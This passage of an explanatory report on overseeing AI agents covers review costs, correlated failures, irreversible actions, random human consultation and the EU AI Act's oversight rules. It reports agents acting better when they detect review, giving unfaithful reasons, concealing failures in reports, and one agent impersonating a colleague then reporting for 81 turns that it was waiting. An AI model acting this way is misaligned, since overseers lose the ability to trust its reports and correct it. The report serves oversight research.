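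Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent automated judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, compared with 33% for human review. They judged what each check could have seen but did not test either one. They also used Claude to analyze the runs and had no second set of human readings to compare with Claude's. However, some runs had an earlier human label for where the error began, and Claude's choice was within one step of that label in 59% of them.

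Checks during the run can also be automatic. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that first errors come early and spread unnoticed, and argues that checking individual steps is likely to catch them sooner and with fewer resources than waiting for the task to fail. The ten-day research campaign included 30 adversarial reviews, which looked for flaws in the work and produced seven critical findings. This suggests the reviews were worth doing, although the count does not show how many flaws they missed.

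### What a reliability target costs in human review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and give a verdict with a confidence level.

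An oversight policy then determines which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The method searches for the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target on one set of cases. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used in the search, because a policy can meet the target on the first set by luck.

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, but needed very different amounts of review to qualify at a target of 76%:

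| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases a person must review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

In 1,000 audits, a hospital would have to review 96 more cases with GPT-5.4. An agent's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision it needs, which also depends on whether the policy can pick out the cases the agent got wrong.

The review percentages look surprisingly high. A perfect reviewer would need to check only about 12% of GPT-5.4's cases, chosen at random, to raise its average accuracy to the 76% target. The reported percentages are probably higher because the method allows for reviewers' mistakes and requires a margin for statistical uncertainty. They would change under a different assumption about the reviewers. Even at 76% accuracy, nearly one audit in four would still be wrong.

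*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a cost. In simplified form, the expected cost of a task is

*agent's cost per decision × all decisions + extra cost of a person × decisions sent to a person + cost of an error × errors that get through.*

Suppose a task involves 200 decisions, each costing two cents if the agent makes it and $5 if a person does. Before errors, the task costs about $54 if 5% of the decisions go to a person and about $14 if 1% do. If sending only 1% lets through one more error in every 100 tasks, it saves money only when an error costs less than about $4,000. An owner who doesn't know the error rate can't tell which option is cheaper.

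### How far the industrial evidence carries over

People overseeing AI agents must be able to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm, just as with other autonomous systems. The formulas for choosing a review interval are harder to apply to agents because they require a failure rate.

#### Failure rates

An agent's failure rate can change with a new model, a different tool or an unfamiliar task, whereas a pump that has failed once in ten years will probably keep failing at a similar rate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the period after release as a separate stage because models, interfaces and tools all change over time.

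Software is much quicker to test than a machine such as a pump. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a serious failure, its owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such runs is below one in 1,000. Collecting that much evidence might take a day for an agent, but it would take decades for a pump. But the owner has to repeat the test for each new version, and the result applies only to work that resembles the test.

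#### Copies that fail together

Plant owners worry that a single cause could disable two spare pumps. AI agents pose a similar risk because the same model, with the same weaknesses, may be running in thousands of sessions.

Suppose 100 sessions each have a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they instead all fail together on the 1% of days when a certain webpage misleads them, the average number of failures is the same, but the failures come 100 at a time, which could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

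The Hugging Face incident shows that large groups of agents can misbehave at once. METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part directly, whereas earlier accounts had assumed one or two. The agents were also exchanging messages, which may explain their similar behavior in addition to their shared model.

The people or programs that check an agent's work also need to be independent. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a checker adds little if it has only the same information as the agent it checks. The two pressure sensors that technicians calibrated with the same faulty procedure had a similar problem.

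#### Speed and effects that nobody can undo

On ships, automatic systems shut machinery down when a fault develops quickly, and the duty engineer handles slower faults. This division also works well for AI agents, because a person cannot judge an action every 15 seconds all night but can review a plan or an unusual pattern of activity.

The division depends on keeping irreversible actions out of the fast group. Chen and colleagues give examples of small mistakes that have lasting effects when an agent controls real software, such as deleting a file or leaking a secret. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight irreversible ones, few enough for a person to approve each. However, the run might have to stop for each approval, and someone would have to be awake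 to give it.

A Claude model classified each action without seeing the whole sequence, so the estimate may miss cases where actions that each look reversible have an irreversible effect when combined. For example, an agent might copy a private file into a folder and later make the folder public. The 0.8% figure is also an average, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for a particular agent that mostly sends emails or payments.

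#### Behaving differently under review

Unlike a bearing, which wears the same way whether or not an inspection is due, an AI agent might learn to recognize the signs of a test or review and behave better while they are present. It would then fail less often in reviewed work than in the rest, so an estimate of its overall failure rate based on reviewed work would be too low. More frequent reviews would not correct this error.

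An agent that can predict its reviews may behave differently just before them, like a crew that cleans the filters every Sunday before the Monday inspection. Unpredictable checks help against this, provided the agent cannot recognize them. It also helps to rely on records the agent cannot edit rather than on its own account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. How often this happens in ordinary use is unknown, but the findings are a reason to test whether reviewed work is typical.

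#### What software makes easier

AI agents are in some ways much easier to oversee than pumps. A mechanic who inspects a pump's bearing for five minutes on Monday has to guess what happened during the week, but a system can record every action an agent takes. The agent's owner can pause all its copies at once, restore files to an earlier version, and rerun the task to find out what went wrong. Stopping a coding agent also does much less harm than stopping a ship's engine near rocks.

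Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, they judged that the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in something like the plan or the instructions. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat an action it has already taken, such as a payment.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its effects on the outside world. In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information through a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody changed the account's name back, and restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have done so.

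To roll a run back, the owner also has to know when it went wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested an automated tool that looks for the decisive error in a coding agent's log. The tool found the right step in 54% to 57% of cases when the error came in the middle of the run, but only 19% to 26% when it came in the first fifth, and errors tend to come early. When the tool was wrong, it chose a step that was too late 81% of the time. An owner who went back to the version just before that step could therefore restore work that already contained the error.

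### Consulting a person at random

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to use human judgment in fast decisions without having a person make each one. Whenever the system needs a person's opinion, it randomly chooses whether to ask for it, with a very small chance of asking, such as one in 100,000. If it doesn't ask, it predicts what the person would have said and uses the prediction.

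The system makes a prediction even when it consults someone, so each consultation tests how well it predicts and provides new training data. The person can also answer long after the decision, which allows what an ordinary approval step could not: hours of careful thought about a choice the system had to make in a second.

The proposal requires a system that is good at predicting human judgment, including in cases nobody foresaw. The system must also be unable to tell in advance which decisions the draw will select, or it could behave well only in those. Christiano also points out that any form of oversight requires the system's cooperation, because a flexible system trying to exclude people would have many opportunities to do so.

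The people consulted also have to judge well. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a system trained on answers like theirs would learn to predict approval. People are more likely to judge well under random consultation because they are asked less often and have more time to answer.

Random consultation is a poor way to catch individual errors. Suppose a fleet of agents makes ten million decisions a day and consults people on one in 100,000, or 100 a day. If the predictions are wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the fleet makes 10,000 wrong decisions a day, and the consultations reveal one of them every ten days on average. The consultations can help the owner estimate the error rate and improve the predictions, but something else has to prevent harm in the meantime. The owner could have the agents consult people more often on riskier decisions and require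 approval for irreversible ones.

Predicting what a person would approve still seems difficult, even in the fairly narrow setting of software development. Anthropic's automated check makes most of its mistakes about whether the user has consented.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much.

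The law's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026).

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but it sets no review interval. Although a single interval would make little sense for both a hiring tool and a medical device, the flexible wording leaves the hardest decision, how often to review, to the companies that make and use the systems. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically provide the required oversight at each decision.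 The EDPS similarly warns that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave companies with unclear duties.

A person's ability to stop a system is of little use if they are asleep when it causes harm. A company that relies on morning reviews would therefore need to show either that its system cannot do serious harm overnight or that an automatic safeguard would stop it. This requirement will not apply to many coding agents, because running unattended overnight does not by itself make a system high-risk under the Act.
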